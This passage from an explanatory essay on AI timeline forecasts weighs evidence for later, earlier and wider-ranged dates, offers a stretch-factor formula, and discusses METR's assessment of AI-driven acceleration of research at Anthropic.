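The comparison with cars works less well for AI that does office work, because people can often discard its mistakes before they cause harm.

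People who expect delays also point to AI's history of hype. Teams in the 2022 tournament cited the poor record of forecasts about advanced AI as a reason for later dates. Muehlhauser (2016) read histories of the field and tracked down the original forecasts from the 1950s to the 1980s. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers often exaggerate it. Herbert Simon famously claimed in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years, but he also predicted that people would keep many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting human-level intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

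By the mid-1970s most researchers had become cautious, and the boom of the 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. So hype about human-level AI had one big peak, which is little evidence of a recurring pattern. Muehlhauser also warns that about 70% of the individual forecasts researchers have collected come from three small groups of people, and he draws no strong conclusions from them.

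The one early survey he found does not show extreme optimism. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would have adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. If the middle group's answers are spread evenly, the median is about 2013. If such computers arrive in 2047, the date in the 2023 survey, the 1972 median will have a stretch factor of 1.8. If they arrive in 2030, it will be 1.4.

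### The case for nearer dates

Forecasts made since 2022 have mostly underestimated AI. The clearest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, because its organisers had fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. By 2025 they could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

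| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question is slightly unfair to the forecasters because it asked for a year, and the organisers could score it this early only if the event came early. The other three questions asked about scores, which could have fallen short of the forecasts but did not. However, all four results come from one fast-moving field, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

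Todd argues that the pattern has continued, and includes himself among those whose forecasts were too slow. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

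Researchers who follow AI closely have made the same mistake over much shorter periods. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works there, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best model's time horizon had already risen from about five hours to about 12 by early March. The margin of error on the newer estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the time horizon could have hardly changed or already passed the forecast.

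The 2026 panel had the same trouble with a stricter version of the test, which requires 80% success. Its median expert expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Other experts have also shortened their timelines. Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that some now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

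The case for nearer dates is weak in that most of its evidence comes from tests with clear answers. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. At least one other cautious forecast was also right. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of predictions, describes a March 2016 poll of leading AI researchers in which none of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence within ten years.

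### The case for wider ranges

Some of the evidence is a reason to be less confident in any date, but not to expect an earlier or later one. The tournament's forecasters who underestimated AI overestimated climate technology. They expected plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, but the plants removed 0.01 million. Knowing only that a forecast is about technology is therefore no reason to assume that its date is too early or too late.

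It is unclear whose AI timelines to believe. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all the questions scored so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-term risks. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that simply continued the current trend.

Experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. AI had solved one by the end of 2026, so the confident group was closer, but nobody could have known that from the survey.

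Some forecasters who expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) soon have made accurate short-term forecasts without any correction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a group in which half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on tests related to AI research, but a year is too short to show whether they are right about HLMI.

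The argument against moving forecasts earlier is weakest for work that a computer can check. Forecasters who are surprised by fast progress in mathematics and coding year after year should expect it to happen again, and widening the range around the same date doesn't account for that. The argument is stronger for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. Machines can't meet that definition until they can do the task that takes longest to automate, and the physical tasks in the 2016 survey were not achieved earlier than forecast.

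### Working out a correction

A simple formula shows how much the choice between these three positions matters. It gives the chance that a milestone arrives within *t* years:

$$P(t) = q \times \Phi\left(\frac{\ln\left(\frac{t}{M \times s}\right)}{\sigma}\right)$$

- *M* is the forecaster's median wait in years, if the milestone ever arrives.
- *s* is the stretch factor you expect, judging by past forecasts of the same kind.
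- σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about the wait. At 0.8, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true wait is between 0.45 and 2.2 times the corrected median.
- *q* is the chance that the milestone ever arrives.
- Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a distance from the median into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%.

The formula multiplies the forecast wait by the stretch factor, measures how far *t* is from the result on a logarithmic scale, and converts that distance into a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a median wait of ten years, with *q* at 95% and σ at 0.8.

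| Past forecasts used as a guide | *s* | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' dates for driverless cars and cultured meat | 2 | 4% | 18% | 48% |
| Mullins's older forecasts that came true | 1 | 18% | 48% | 77% |
| Researchers' 2016 dates for tasks AI has since done | 0.5 | 48% | 77% | 91% |
| None in particular, with σ raised to 1.5 | 1 | 31% | 48% | 64% |

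The same forecast gives an 18% or a 77% chance within ten years, depending on the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge it. In the last row, a wider range leaves the ten-year chance unchanged but raises the five-year chance from 18% to 31%, so a wider range does not mean AI is safely far off.

People who can't decide which reference class is right could weight the first three rows equally. That gives 23%, 48% and 72%, close to the formula's results with *s* at 1 and a somewhat wider range. So widening the range without shifting it is also the sensible choice for anyone who finds the other two positions equally convincing.

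The formula also works on real forecasts. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the 2026 panel's median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Those answers fit *M* = 24 years and σ of about 0.8, and *q* is 80%. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 11% if the panel's forecast needs no correction, 2% if AGI takes twice as long as the panel expects, and 33% if it takes half as long.

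The effect of question wording is nearly as large as these corrections. With σ at 0.8 and *q* at 1, a 30% chance of HLMI within 40 years implies a median wait of 61 years. Asking in 2016 for a probability instead of a year therefore had the same effect as a stretch factor of 1.5.

The stretch factors are uncertain. The 0.5 factor leaves out the overdue tasks and reflects what researchers believed in 2016, and some have since changed their minds. Applying it to a forecaster who has already allowed for the past underestimates would count the same evidence twice. But progress on time horizons quickly overtook the panel's forecasts, which suggests that many forecasters had not fully allowed for those underestimates by the spring of 2026.

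### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The forecasts for 2027 rely heavily on evidence that AI already helps to build better AI. If it does, forecasts based on past rates of progress will give dates that are too late. METR checked whether AI was doing this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, by interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

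METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

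The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test results, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is also unclear whether the result applies to messier work without clear answers.

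Anthropic's public claim about how much AI had sped up its research was more modest than its private one, even though companies that sell AI have a reason to exaggerate its progress. In August it announced that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agree with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they think those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

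In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

She also argues that a doubling is more impressive than it sounds. Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in research work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods:

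$$2^2 = 4 \quad \text{to} \quad 3^2 = 9$$

Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put it at 12. Cotra's last step also gives a reason for caution, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed amount of help from AI speeds up research only temporarily. AI's help must then keep growing to hold the pace at double.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because of METR's report. They estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All of them now expect one in 2027.

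A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also shows that the AI Futures Project's model was unreliable in a way the group has not yet explained. Its *AI 2027* scenario also predicted faster progress than has occurred. The group's latest estimate is that measurable progress has run at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

The formula can also account for the acceleration. If progress towards a milestone speeds up by a factor *a* and the forecaster assumed the old pace, the remaining wait shrinks to 1/*a* of the forecast. For the ten-year forecast in the table, the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years is 77% with METR's central estimate of 2, 60% with its low figure of 1.3, and 87% with its high figure of 3. It is 63% with the 1.4 for all developers. These figures hold only if the acceleration lasts and extends to whatever the milestone requires. The second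 condition is doubtful for HLMI, because faster work on software does not by itself produce robots or the data to train them.

### Questions to ask about a date

The speaker's record matters, though each group's record covers only particular subjects. Todd estimates that AI company leaders' forecasts take one to three times as long to come true as they say. He found that superforecasters underestimated AI the most, so their dates for AI capabilities should probably be earlier. Elon Musk's missed dates for self-driving Teslas are a reason to discount his dates for other things he sells.

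Even a large correction to a forecast may change little when the date is close. If a company leader forecasts something for July 2027, about seven months away, tripling the wait moves the date to September 2028. Tripling a 20-year wait adds 40 years.

A forecast also needs a milestone that someone could check. In November 2023, Musk said that AI would surpass the smartest human within three years. By November 2026, AI had solved some famous open problems in mathematics, but any adult could still do some things better. Musk did not say what the AI had to do, so his supporters and critics can each claim to be right. A forecast like this deserves almost no weight, because no one can tell whether it came true.

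Even precise milestones differ in difficulty. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 50% chance that AI could replace truck drivers within ten years and AI researchers within 50. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace AI researchers in 2027, 11 years after the survey, which would be a stretch factor of about 0.2. HLMI requires AI that could replace both, along with surgeons, shop assistants and every other worker, so it can't arrive until AI can do the last of these jobs.

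The weight a date deserves also depends on whether it is for what AI will be able to do or for how widely people will use it. The 2016 survey was about ability, as is most of the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI. Forecasts of use have more often been too early. The researchers' dates suit a government deciding when to prepare for dangerous abilities, because one laboratory is enough to create the danger. A student choosing a career needs to know when employers will stop hiring, and they are still hiring radiologists ten years after Hinton's advice.
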